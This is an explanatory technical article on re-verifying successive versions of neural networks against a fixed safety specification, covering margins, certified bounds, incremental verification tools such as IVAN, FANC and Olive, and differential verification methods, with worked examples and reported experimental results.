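# Re-verifying successive AI model versions against a fixed safety specification

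## Model versions, specifications and margins

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a neural network behaves acceptably on every input of a stated kind. Unlike a test set, which is always finite, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, such as every image that differs slightly in pixel brightness from a given photograph. Researchers have developed such proofs mostly for networks of modest size, such as image classifiers, controllers and aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Each proof applies to one network with fixed parameters, but developers update the networks they deploy.

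### Networks and their updates

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x (pixels, sensor readings) and returns another list, f(x). Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, usually written θ, and training sets them. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) write an update as a list of changes u added to the parameters, giving new parameters θ + u. A version is one fixed θ that a developer proposes for use. Versions are numbered from 0, the first one verified.

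Developers update networks for many reasons. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual ones: quantization, which stores parameters at lower numerical precision so the network needs fewer computing resources to run; pruning, which removes weights that contribute little; fine-tuning, which continues training on further data; and repair, which adjusts weights to correct known wrong outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add external pressures, including inputs that drift away from the training data, newly discovered vulnerabilities and changing regulation.

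Strictly speaking, any of these changes invalidates an existing proof. A proof about a network is a chain of calculations using its particular weights. It might show that one unit cannot exceed 0.7, so the next cannot exceed 1.9, so the output stays above zero. If the weights change, those steps no longer follow, even if the conclusion is still true.

A model that satisfies its specification may stop satisfying it after an update, even one as mild as quantization, which only rounds the arithmetic. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes earlier work that built a network which satisfies or violates its specification depending on the numerical precision, and that found the same discrepancy in networks used in practice. *QVIP* (2022), a paper on a verification tool for quantized networks, cites earlier research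 showing that robustness is not monotonic in the number of bits when networks are quantized after training, so a network can pass at one precision and fail at a higher one.

### Specifications

A specification has two parts: a region X of inputs, and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in X. Most verification work uses conditions of one standard form:

c·f(x) ≥ 0 for all x in X

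Here c is a list of fixed numbers, one for each output, and c·f(x) is the weighted sum of the outputs. For example, a classifier that returns one score per class and picks the highest might be required to keep labelling a certain photograph "cat" even if every pixel shifts by up to ε. Then X is the set of all images within ε of the photograph, and c has 1 in the position for cat, −1 in the position for dog and 0 elsewhere, so the condition requires the cat score to be at least as high as the dog score. The full requirement needs one such inequality for each wrong class. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combines these inequalities into one by taking the smallest difference between the correct class's score and any other class's score.

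A verifier can handle a threshold other than 0 by adding a constant to the biases of the last layer. *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains that it can also merge the linear condition, with its list c, into that layer's weights. The network then has a single output, and the verifier checks whether that output ever drops below zero.

The specification does not depend on the parameters, and in practice it is stored in a separate file. The field's annual competition, most recently reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), uses the standard formats ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications. A developer can therefore keep the same specification file for years and check each new version against it.

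Some formal requirements are looser than the standard worst-case form above. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require that an average score over a distribution of data stay below a threshold. In their experiments, the score is the error rate on a task, so a model can meet the requirement despite an occasional bad output.

Both kinds of condition cover only the network's outputs, but most people who worry about safety care about what happens afterwards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework that also covers the effects of those outputs. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including the uncertainties. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The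 verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally as a proof that others can audit. For a self-driving car, the specification might be an ordered set of driving rules, and the world model a set of traffic scenarios with models of the other road users. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong, starting with tests whose coverage has a known bound. Most of the literature on updates deals with proofs about single networks, which are a narrow case of this framework, with a specification over inputs and outputs and little or no world model. Whether anyone can write adequate specifications and world models for general-purpose systems is disputed.

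### Margins, bounds and verifiers

The margin of a version is the smallest value that c·f(x) takes over the region X. The version satisfies the specification if its margin is zero or more, and a negative margin means that some input in X produces a forbidden output.

Margins have the units of the model's output. If the output is a distance in metres, a drop in the margin from 2 to 1 is a loss of one metre. Classifier scores have no fixed scale, so doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles the margin without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Comparing margins across versions makes sense only when the specification stays the same and the outputs keep their meaning.

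Computing a margin exactly is hard because the verification problem for ReLU networks with linear specifications is NP-complete, as Henzinger and colleagues recount. No known method avoids running times that can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The brute-force approach treats each ReLU as either on or off, which makes the network linear and easy to minimise in each case, but n ReLUs give 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers therefore compute a certified bound, a number that is provably no higher than the margin and takes less computation to find. If the bound is zero or more, the margin must be as well, and the proof is complete. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) identifies interval arithmetic as the method of this kind that needs the least computation. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value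 for each unit through the network and ignores how the units depend on one another.

A certified bound can be far below the margin. Ugare and colleagues give the example of a network with four ReLUs whose specification requires the output plus 14 to be at least 0. The verifier's first lower bound on that sum was −7, which was too low to prove the specification. It then proved the specification by dividing the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound.

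A verifier is sound if it never passes a version that violates the specification, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a complete verifier as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A verifier that computes one certified bound and stops is sound but incomplete. Even tools that go on to divide the problem run under a time limit, so they too can stop without a verdict. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading one, α,β-CROWN, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

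A verifier can have bugs in its code even when its method is sound. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the usual search methods miss, ran well-known verifiers on them, and found bugs in three, including α,β-CROWN. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the gap between the network described mathematically and the one that runs on a chip with rounded arithmetic. A pass guarantees that the deployed version meets the specification only if the verifier is sound for the arithmetic that version uses.

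### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The network has seven parameters: two weights into the hidden units (1 and −1), two hidden biases (both 0), two weights out (both −1) and an output bias of 3. The input x could represent a scaled sensor reading, and the output f(x) the distance in metres that a controller keeps from an obstacle. The specification requires f(x) ≥ 0 for every x from −1 to 1.

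For positive x, the second unit is off and the output is 3 − x. For negative x, the first unit is off and the output is 3 + x. The lowest output, 2, occurs at both ends of the range, so version 0 has a margin of 2.

Interval arithmetic gives a weaker answer. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, and the method must allow for both reaching 1 together, although one is always off when the other is on. Its certified bound is therefore 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The method that Li and colleagues explain does better because it replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, so the output is at least 2, which is the true margin. In larger networks, the slack in the lines accumulates from layer to layer, and the bound rarely equals the true margin.

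Now an update changes one weight. The weight from the first unit to the output goes from −1 to −2, which gives version 1:

f(x) = 3 − 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The lowest value is now 1, at x = 1. The new version still satisfies the specification, with half the margin. A second update, to −2.5, gives version 2.

| Version | Weight from first unit | Margin | Interval bound | Verdict from intervals alone |
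|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | verified |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | verified |
| 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | unknown |

Like the other two versions, version 2 satisfies the specification, but interval arithmetic can no longer prove it. A complete verifier could split the range at x = 0, where the units switch on and off, and compute the exact value of 0.5.

The bound can also fall while the margin stays the same. If the other outgoing weight in version 1 is changed from −1 to −2, the output at x = −1 drops from 2 to 1. This equals the existing minimum, so the margin is still 1, but the interval bound falls from 0 to −1. Certified bounds tracked across versions therefore reflect both the looseness of the method and the behaviour of the network, and anyone tracking them needs a way to tell the two apart.

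### The envelope

The envelope is the set of all versions that satisfy the specification. The same idea appears in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, where Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) define the "maximal safe set of weights" as every choice of weights for which all inputs in a given region lead to outputs in a given safe set. They note that computing this set is not straightforward, and find parts of it instead.

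The small network's envelope can be drawn in the plane when its outgoing weights are −v and −w, with v and w at least 0, and the other five parameters are fixed. The margin is then 3 minus the larger of v and w, so the envelope is the square in which neither exceeds 3. Interval arithmetic can certify only the versions with v + w ≤ 3, which form a triangle with half the area of the square.

The margin measures how far the output is from the edge, but the size of the update that would reduce it to zero depends on the parameters. In version 0, the margin reaches zero if the weight into the first hidden unit rises from 1 to 3, while in version 1 a rise to 1.5 is enough.

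A complete verifier passes versions 0, 1 and 2, while the margin falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5. Below, "migration" means a fall in margin across a series of versions that all pass. Another update that changed the weight to −2.9 would also pass. Each pass shows that a version is inside the envelope, but not how close it is to the edge or whether the series is heading there. To find that out, a developer would have to check something beyond the specification itself.

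## Verify every version in full and reuse the earlier proof

The simplest response to an update is to verify the new version against the same specification, over all the inputs the specification covers, as though no earlier version existed. The verdict then depends only on the new parameters, not on how many versions came before or by what margin they passed.

Research on this approach is mostly about reducing the computation it needs. When Ugare and colleagues wrote, complete verifiers had to start again after even a slight change to a network. They say this is why developers still judged networks mainly by accuracy on a test set. Their tool, IVAN, uses the record of a verifier's proof that one version meets the specification to shorten the proof for the next.

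Software engineers have long reused proofs in this way, but a change to a program usually touches only a small part of it. An update to a network typically shifts weights in many layers at once, which rarely leaves an untouched part whose proof the verifier can keep. Ugare and colleagues also tried the built-in "warm start" of Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial optimisation solver, and found no significant speedup.

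### Branch and bound

IVAN builds on branch and bound, the method behind most complete verifiers. The verifier alternates between a bounding step and a branching step. In the bounding step, it encloses the network's possible values in a larger, simpler set to keep the calculation manageable, then uses that set to compute a certified bound. If the bound is zero or more, the proof is complete. A negative bound comes with a candidate counterexample, the point at which the low value occurs. A genuine counterexample disproves the specification and ends the search. If the candidate is spurious, meaning that it lies in a part of the set the network can never reach, the verifier moves to the branching step, where it divides the problem into two subproblems and bounds each separately.

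Version 2 of the small network in the previous section needs one round of this. Its output is 3 − 2.5·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x from −1 to 1. The interval bound is −0.5, but the counterexample is spurious because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, the second ReLU is off and the bound is 0.5. For x < 0, the first ReLU is off and the bound is 2. Neither bound is negative, so version 2 passes after three bound computations.

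Verifiers commonly divide problems in one of two ways. In ReLU splitting, the verifier creates one subproblem where the input to a chosen ReLU is at least 0 and another where it is below 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounding step no longer has to approximate it. The verifier considers only ReLUs whose inputs could have either sign, and uses a scoring rule to pick the one that looks most likely to tighten the bound.

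Input splitting cuts the range of one input in half. It works with any activation function, but it is impractical for image networks, which have too many inputs. Ugare and colleagues use it for ACAS-XU, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with few inputs. In the small network the two methods coincide, because the input to the first ReLU is x itself.

The splits form a tree. The root is the whole problem, each split gives a node two children, and the leaves of a finished proof are the subproblems that the verifier could solve directly.

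### How IVAN reuses the tree

Ugare and colleagues call this record a specification tree. With ReLU splitting, each label gives only a ReLU and the sign of its input, such as "the input to ReLU 3 is at least 0". The labels contain no weights, so the tree can also be used for any other network with the same architecture.

The finished tree for the paper's example, the four-ReLU network mentioned earlier, has nine nodes, four that the verifier had to split and five leaves. An updated network with slightly different weights produces a tree of the same shape, so verifying it from scratch takes another nine boundings.

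With plain reuse, the verifier starts at the leaves of the old tree. The four inner nodes were inconclusive last time and would probably be inconclusive again, so it skips them. All five leaves pass in the example, so the verifier needs only five boundings and no splits. A tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so when the old tree fits exactly, plain reuse avoids a little less than half the boundings.

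A larger saving requires a smaller tree. IVAN looks back at each split in the old proof and measures how far the bound rose in each half. The smaller of the two rises is the improvement from that split. Averaging the improvement over every place where the verifier split a given ReLU gives that ReLU an observed score. For the new version, IVAN ranks the ReLUs by a mixture:

new score = α·(usual score) + (1 − α)·(observed score − θ)

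Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the usual scoring rule, and θ is the observed score below which a ReLU moves down the ranking. In the example, the verifier restarts from the root with the new ranking and needs five bounding steps and two splits.

Reordering the splits conflicts with reusing the tree, because a verifier that starts from a finished tree keeps the old order. IVAN resolves this by pruning. It removes each split that improved the bound by no more than θ, keeps the half whose bound was closer to the parent's, and attaches the later splits in that half directly to the parent. In the example, the split at the root had barely improved the bound. Removing it and one of its two branches leaves a tree of five nodes, including three leaves. All three leaves pass on the new version, so full IVAN needs three boundings instead of the nine needed for a fresh start.

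### How large an update the tree survives

Ugare and colleagues prove a limit on the change that a tree can absorb, for the case in which an update alters only the last layer. If the old tree proved the specification for the old version, it also proves it for the new one, without further splits, provided that

size of the change ≤ LB / (‖c‖·η)

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. LB is the lowest certified bound among the leaves, ‖c‖ is the length of the vector c, and η is the maximum length of the vector of values entering the last layer. A change of a given size can lower c·f(x) by at most that size times ‖c‖ times η, so the bound cannot fall below zero if this product does not exceed LB.

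In the small network, ‖c‖ is 1. After the split at x = 0, η is also 1, because one ReLU is off and the other is at most 1. The leaf bounds give a permitted change of 2 for version 0, 1 for version 1 and 0.5 for version 2. These numbers equal the margins, and the limit is exact here because moving the weight in version 2 from −2.5 to −3 brings the output to zero at x = 1. In general, the closer the certified bound is to zero, the smaller the update must be for the theorem to guarantee that the old tree suffices.

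The theorem does not cover changes to earlier layers, and the paper leaves the analysis of full IVAN to future work. The old tree may still work for larger updates. If some of its leaves fail, the verifier splits them further.

### What the experiments measured

Ugare and colleagues tested six kinds of network. Five classify images, either handwritten digits from MNIST or small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and their specifications required the label to stay the same when each pixel shifts slightly. The sixth, ACAS-XU, had a standard set of specifications from the verification competition. To create the updated versions, the researchers quantized the networks to 16-bit and 8-bit integers. In a separate stress test, they changed every weight in the image classifiers at random by 2, 5 or 10 per cent.

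IVAN's geometric mean speedup over verification from scratch was 2.4 times on the image classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS-XU. The table gives the speedup for each network. A number below 1 means that IVAN was slower.

| Network | Hidden units | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS-XU | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
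| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The gain is smaller for 8-bit than for 16-bit quantization on every network, which may be because coarser rounding changes the weights more, so the old tree fits less well. At 10 per cent random change, the old tree hindered verification on four of the five networks tested.

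A few hard problems accounted for most of the time saved. On the fully connected MNIST network with 16-bit quantization, 86 easy problems took 19 seconds from scratch and 18 with IVAN, while 12 harder ones went from 160 seconds to 23. The largest speedup was 43 times, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. In that case, pruning had cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28, and the verifier had to bound 14 of those. IVAN also solved a few problems that the ordinary verifier could not finish within the time limit, and it never timed out on a problem that the ordinary verifier had proved.

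The experiments include neither fine-tuning nor repair. The paper argues that a 2 per cent change to every weight already exceeds the overall effect of practical methods such as quantization, pruning and fine-tuning. That is plausible for light fine-tuning, but the paper does not measure it. The experiments also test only single updates, so they do not show how useful a tree remains over a long series of them.

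### Other ways to reuse a proof across versions

IVAN followed FANC, a tool for incomplete verifiers. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) introduced FANC, which relies on the observation that similar networks produce similar values in their middle layers. In the paper's example, a unit computes five times the sum of two inputs, one ranging from 0 to 0.1 and the other from 0.3 to 0.4, so its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If an update changes the first input's weight from 5 to 4, the range becomes 1.5 to 2.4, which lies inside the old one.

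FANC takes advantage of this with templates. A template is a region of values at some middle layer, often a simple box, from which the remaining layers provably produce only permitted outputs. FANC makes each template as large as it can without losing this guarantee. To check a new set of inputs, the verifier computes the range of values they produce at that layer. If the range fits inside the template, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Otherwise the verifier continues as usual, so FANC proves as much as the verifier would on its own.

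A template that is valid for one version may be invalid for the next, because the remaining layers have changed too. FANC therefore adjusts each template until it is valid for the new version. On quantized networks, the median speedup was 1.55 times and the maximum was 4.1. On networks with between 10 and 90 per cent of their weights removed, the median was 1.48 and the maximum was 2.8. The specifications covered rotation, brightening and changes to a few pixels or a small patch. Templates are most useful when a specification generates large numbers of similar checks for each image, as many of these do.

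A later tool, Olive, is designed to find violations sooner. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, point out that IVAN uses the old tree to decide which subproblems to check but not which to check first. A single genuine counterexample is enough to show that the new version violates the specification, so the verifier should begin where one is most likely. Olive ranks the subproblems using the results from the old version. In a small example on the tool's website, Zhang and colleagues count six verifier calls from scratch and three with IVAN. Olive starts with a leaf whose result in the old tree was 0.5, lower than the results of the other leaves at the same depth, and finds the counterexample immediately.

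Olive has a greedy variant that always follows the ranking, and a balanced one that sometimes tries less likely subproblems in case the old tree is misleading. On 1,445 verification problems from 15 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Olive did clearly better than IVAN where counterexamples existed and about as well where the specification held. A developer whose updates nearly always pass would therefore gain little by switching from IVAN to Olive.

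In *Utilization of UNSAT Configuration for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, a research group at POSTECH, a South Korean university, proposes storing more of the old proof. When a verifier shows that a subproblem contains no counterexample, it labels the subproblem "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable). Under the proposal, the verifier would also extract the conditions that ruled out a counterexample, store them in a database, and use them to dismiss matching subproblems in similar networks before doing any heavy computation. The group reports no results yet.

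As outlined, POSTECH's proposal could let the verifier pass a version that violates the specification, a risk that IVAN and FANC avoid. A subproblem with no counterexample in the old network may have one in the new network, and the outline includes no step that checks the stored conditions against the new weights.

All these methods depend on the two networks being similar. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) states that they must have the same architecture and similar parameters. If an update adds a layer or replaces the model with a newly trained one, the developer has to run full verification again.

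### Reuse across inputs of one network

Some research on proof reuse concerns a single fixed network rather than updates. A specification for an image classifier may involve thousands of separate checks on one network, and a verifier can reuse work from one check in the next. Templates originated in shared certificates, a technique that reuses proofs across different input regions of the same network. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026), this technique reduced verification effort by a factor of up to 2.9. FANC extended the idea to changed networks.

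The reuse of branch-and-bound trees has spread from successive versions of a network to successive questions about one network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) borrows the idea from IVAN and applies it to questions that usually differ in only one or a few input features. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also handles related questions about one network, reusing combinations of splits that the verifier has already ruled out.

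Das and colleagues studied when templates save time. If L is the number of layers and k the layer with the template, they estimate the speedup as

S = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ·(L − k)/L)

where ρ is the share of checks that fit inside a template. The overhead is the cost of building templates, spread over all the checks, plus the cost of comparing each check with them. In a seven-layer network with a template at layer 3, a match rate of 80 per cent and no overhead would give a speedup of about 1.8. If nothing matches, only the overhead remains and verification slows down. A later layer usually brings more matches but leaves fewer layers to skip.

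The match rate depends heavily on the network. A ReLU is stable for a given check if its input cannot change sign over the inputs that check covers, and unstable otherwise. A template that covers many checks has to treat a ReLU as unstable if it is unstable in any of them. When different checks make different ReLUs unstable, the template accumulates so much uncertainty that the verifier can't prove anything from it. In tests on twelve networks, match rates were generally lower after standard training than after training methods that optimise for provable robustness.

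Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, runs 200 sample checks per image, then decides whether to use templates and where to place them. They tested it in 48 configurations, with 750,000 checks per network. FastCert was faster than the earlier fixed placement in 46 configurations, equally fast in one and slightly slower in one. The full paper reports an average speedup of 1.13 times, although the abstract on their laboratory's website gives 1.3. Where templates could not help, fixed placement slowed verification by 10.1 per cent on average and FastCert by 1.6 per cent.

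Each check in the study covered one image and one network, so these figures do not measure re-verification after an update. They do suggest a limit for FANC, which relies on the same kind of template, because carrying templates over to a new version is unlikely to save much if they rarely match on the original network.

### Why errors do not build up

IVAN gives the next verification a way of dividing the problem and a ranking of the ReLUs, but no conclusions. The verifier recomputes the bound for every leaf with the new weights, and the new version passes only if every bound is zero or more.

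The old tree also covers every input. Whatever the weights are, the value a given ReLU receives is either at least 0 or below 0, so each input belongs to one half of every split and ends up in exactly one leaf. An update can only move an input from one leaf to another. Ugare and colleagues use this fact to prove that IVAN is sound. Pruning preserves it because removing a split produces another tree with the same property. They also prove that IVAN is complete. The verifier never splits the same ReLU twice along one path, so the search must end.

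In the small network, suppose the next update moves the weight from −2.5 to −2.9, giving version 3. Starting from version 2's tree, the verifier bounds the two leaves at 0.1 and 2, so version 3 passes after two boundings instead of three. If the update had instead moved the weight to −3.1, the first leaf would have a bound of −0.1. The output at the candidate x = 1 would also be −0.1, making it a genuine counterexample, and the verifier would reject the version even though version 2 passed on the same tree.

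The best argument for judging each version alone is that small differences between versions don't accumulate in the result. The hundredth version passes because of a complete proof about that version, just as the first did. A method that only showed that each version stays close to its predecessor would have to add up ninety-nine small differences, and the total could exceed the margin of version 0. A developer who discards or distrusts the old record loses only time. Even a tampered tree would be harmless, provided the verifier first confirmed that every split still has both of its halves.

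FANC is safe for a similar reason. It makes each template valid for the new version before using it. Neither tool protects against a bug in the bounding step, which could produce a false pass for any version. Verification from scratch carries the same risk, and reuse does not increase it.

Verification can take more computation with each version, although errors do not accumulate. Under plain reuse the tree never shrinks, because the verifier starts from all the old leaves and may add more. Over a long series of versions, the tree could fill with splits that only some earlier version needed. Pruning removes some of them, and the developer can always verify from scratch.

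### What a pass leaves out

The verifier checks only whether each leaf's bound is below zero. Once a bound reaches zero, the verifier marks the subproblem as solved, so it treats a leaf at 0.1 the same as a leaf at 50. IVAN's final output is "verified" or a counterexample.

The verifier already computes these bounds as it runs. IVAN uses them to score splits, and Olive uses the old ones to rank subproblems by how close they came to a violation. The lowest bound among the leaves is also a certified bound for the whole version, so a developer could record it with almost no extra computation.

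That number can mislead because the verifier stops splitting once the bounds reach zero. In the small network, interval arithmetic proves versions 0 and 1 at the root, and the verifier splits the problem only for version 2. The recorded bounds for the three versions are 1, 0 and 0.5, while the true margins are 2, 1 and 0.5. Bounding all three versions on the same two-leaf tree would give the true margins, but the verifier does not need to split versions 0 and 1 to prove them. A developer who compared the recorded bounds of versions 1 and 2 would conclude that the update had increased the margin, when it had halved it.

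## Verify the difference between a version and its predecessor

A specification leaves most of a network's behaviour unconstrained. The small network's specification only requires the distance to stay at or above zero for x from −1 to 1. An update could raise the distance at x = 0 from 3 metres to 30 and still pass full verification. An engineer who had tuned the rest of the machine to the old behaviour would want to know about that change. A developer can catch such changes by proving a limit on how far the new version's outputs differ from those of the version it replaces.

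The comparison needs no separate specification because the old version is the standard. A new version therefore passes when it repeats a forbidden output from the old version, and may fail when it corrects one.

### Comparing two versions of a program

The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers routinely run a new version of a program on the old version's test inputs and look into any output that has changed. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, describe this as reasoning by induction, in which programmers check the first version while the program is still simple, then check each later version against the one before. They propose replacing the tests with a proof that the two versions give the same output on every input. If the proof fails, the programmer decides whether the difference is a bug or an intended change.

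*Automating Regression Verification* (Felsing, Grebing and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that merges two versions of a C program into one and passes the result to an existing verifier. Where a function's text has not changed, the tool treats both copies as one black box that returns equal results for equal inputs, so the verifier does not have to analyse the function's contents. The paper points out that the effort therefore depends mainly on how much the two versions differ, and much less on program size. In one example, two functions add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in opposite orders. The solver took about three seconds to find a relation between the two that proves them equivalent, without needing the formula n(n + 1)/2.

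Black boxes work well for local edits. But when a function changes, the tool must prove that the change makes no difference before it can treat that function, or any function that calls it directly or indirectly, as a black box. In a neural network, every unit in effect calls all the units in the previous layer, so an update that touches every layer leaves no units to treat as black boxes. Exact equality is also too strict a requirement, since even rounding the weights changes almost every output slightly.

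Equality is often too strict a requirement for programs as well. Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013) note in *Differential Assertion Checking* that most software changes alter behaviour in some way. They propose a narrower check of whether there is an input on which the old version meets all its assertions and the new version breaks one. If there is none, the new version is "relatively correct". They illustrate this with a routine that copies text into a buffer. The faulty version reads the next character before checking that there is room for it, and the repaired version checks first. Proving the repaired version safe by itself would require facts about the size of each buffer, but none of these are needed to prove that it touches no memory that the faulty version does not touch. If the faulty version is instead treated as the new one, the check fails and exposes the bug with a counterexample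 in which the buffer has size 0 and the source address is invalid.

Relative correctness requires a new version to meet the specification wherever the old one does, and it suits programs that nobody has fully verified. It adds nothing for a network whose version 0 has passed full verification, because the old version then meets the specification on every covered input and the new one must too, which full verification already requires.

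### Two definitions of equivalence

Most comparisons of networks use one of two definitions. Let f be the old version, g the new one and X the set of covered inputs.

- **ε-equivalence:** the outputs of f and g differ by at most ε for every x in X. The difference can be the largest gap in any single output, or another measure of length.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** f and g give their highest score to the same class for every x in X.

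*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends ε-equivalence for networks that predict quantities and top-1 equivalence for classifiers. Neither property implies the other. If an update moves the scores for cat and dog from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each score changes by only 0.02, but the label flips. If it moves them from 2 and 1 to 200 and 100, the label stays the same even though the scores are 100 times larger.

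Comparing two networks is no easier in principle than verifying one. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that top-1 equivalence is in the same complexity class as ε-equivalence and the ordinary verification problem. Any practical advantage of comparing them must come from the similarity of the two networks.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

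The obvious way to bound the difference is to compute an output interval for each network and subtract one from the other. Take version 0 of the small network, f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and an update that touches both layers. The weight into the first unit rises from 1 to 1.1, and the weight out of it goes from −1 to −1.2:

g(x) = 3 − 1.2·ReLU(1.1x) − ReLU(−x)

Interval arithmetic puts f between 1 and 3, and g between 0.68 and 3. Subtracting puts g − f between 0.68 − 3 = −2.32 and 3 − 1 = 2. This range is far too wide because it allows f to take its highest value at one input while g takes its lowest at another, even though both receive the same x. Even two identical copies of version 0 would appear to differ by up to 2.

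Differential verification carries an interval for the difference itself through both networks at once:

1. The inputs are the same, so the difference starts at 0.
2. The first unit receives 1.1x in the new version and x in the old one. The difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The second unit has not changed, so its difference is 0.
3. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the first unit's outputs also differ by between −0.1 and 0.1.
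4. The change in the output is the new weight times the change in the unit, plus the change in the weight times the unit's old value. The first part is −1.2 times a number between −0.1 and 0.1, and the second is −0.2 times a number between 0 and 1. Together they lie between −0.32 and 0.12.

The true range of the difference is −0.32 to 0. Tracking the difference directly gives an interval about a tenth as wide as subtracting the two networks' separate intervals does, and its lower end is exact. The interval is narrower because the method subtracts the weights before any error builds up, whereas computing separate intervals accumulates error in both networks before the subtraction.

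*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced this approach for neural networks. It loses precision at a ReLU that could be on or off. Before the ReLU, the tool may hold the difference as a formula in the inputs, such as 0.1x, but afterwards it keeps only a numeric lower and upper bound. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) keeps more of the formula by bounding the difference above and below with sloped planes. It also gives some of these differences their own variables, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers.

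Their worked example has two inputs between −2 and 2 and two hidden layers of two units each, and the update rounds every weight to a whole number. The methods bound the change in the output as follows:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting separate bounds | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloped planes only | −1.97 | 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with added variables | −1.65 | 1.18 |

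If the bound exceeds the permitted ε, NeuroDiff splits the input region in two and repeats the check on each half. Paulsen and Wang report that, on 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times as accurate. Both networks must have the same layout, but pruning is allowed because a removed connection is equivalent to one with weight 0.

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, represents values with zonotopes. In a zonotope, each unit's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. When the next layer combines two units that depend on the same unknown, their terms in that unknown can cancel, which plain intervals don't allow. VeryDiff keeps one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them.

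*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) has since applied the technique to the robustness of single networks. In a simple demonstration with two identical copies of a network, the differential zonotope gives a difference of exactly 0.

### What the tools can prove

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks that had been pruned and, in some cases, trained further. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and hidden layers of 50 units. The networks for handwritten digits range from two hidden layers of 100 units to three of 1,024. The networks for classifying particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider have only 40 to 160 hidden units, but the researchers tried to verify them over much larger parts of their input space. The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, which was given each pair of networks as one combined network.

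| Networks | Requirement | Checks | Proved by VeryDiff | Disproved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 153 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 62 | 175 |
| Particle jets | same class where confident | 1,600 | 77 | 1,427 | 18 |

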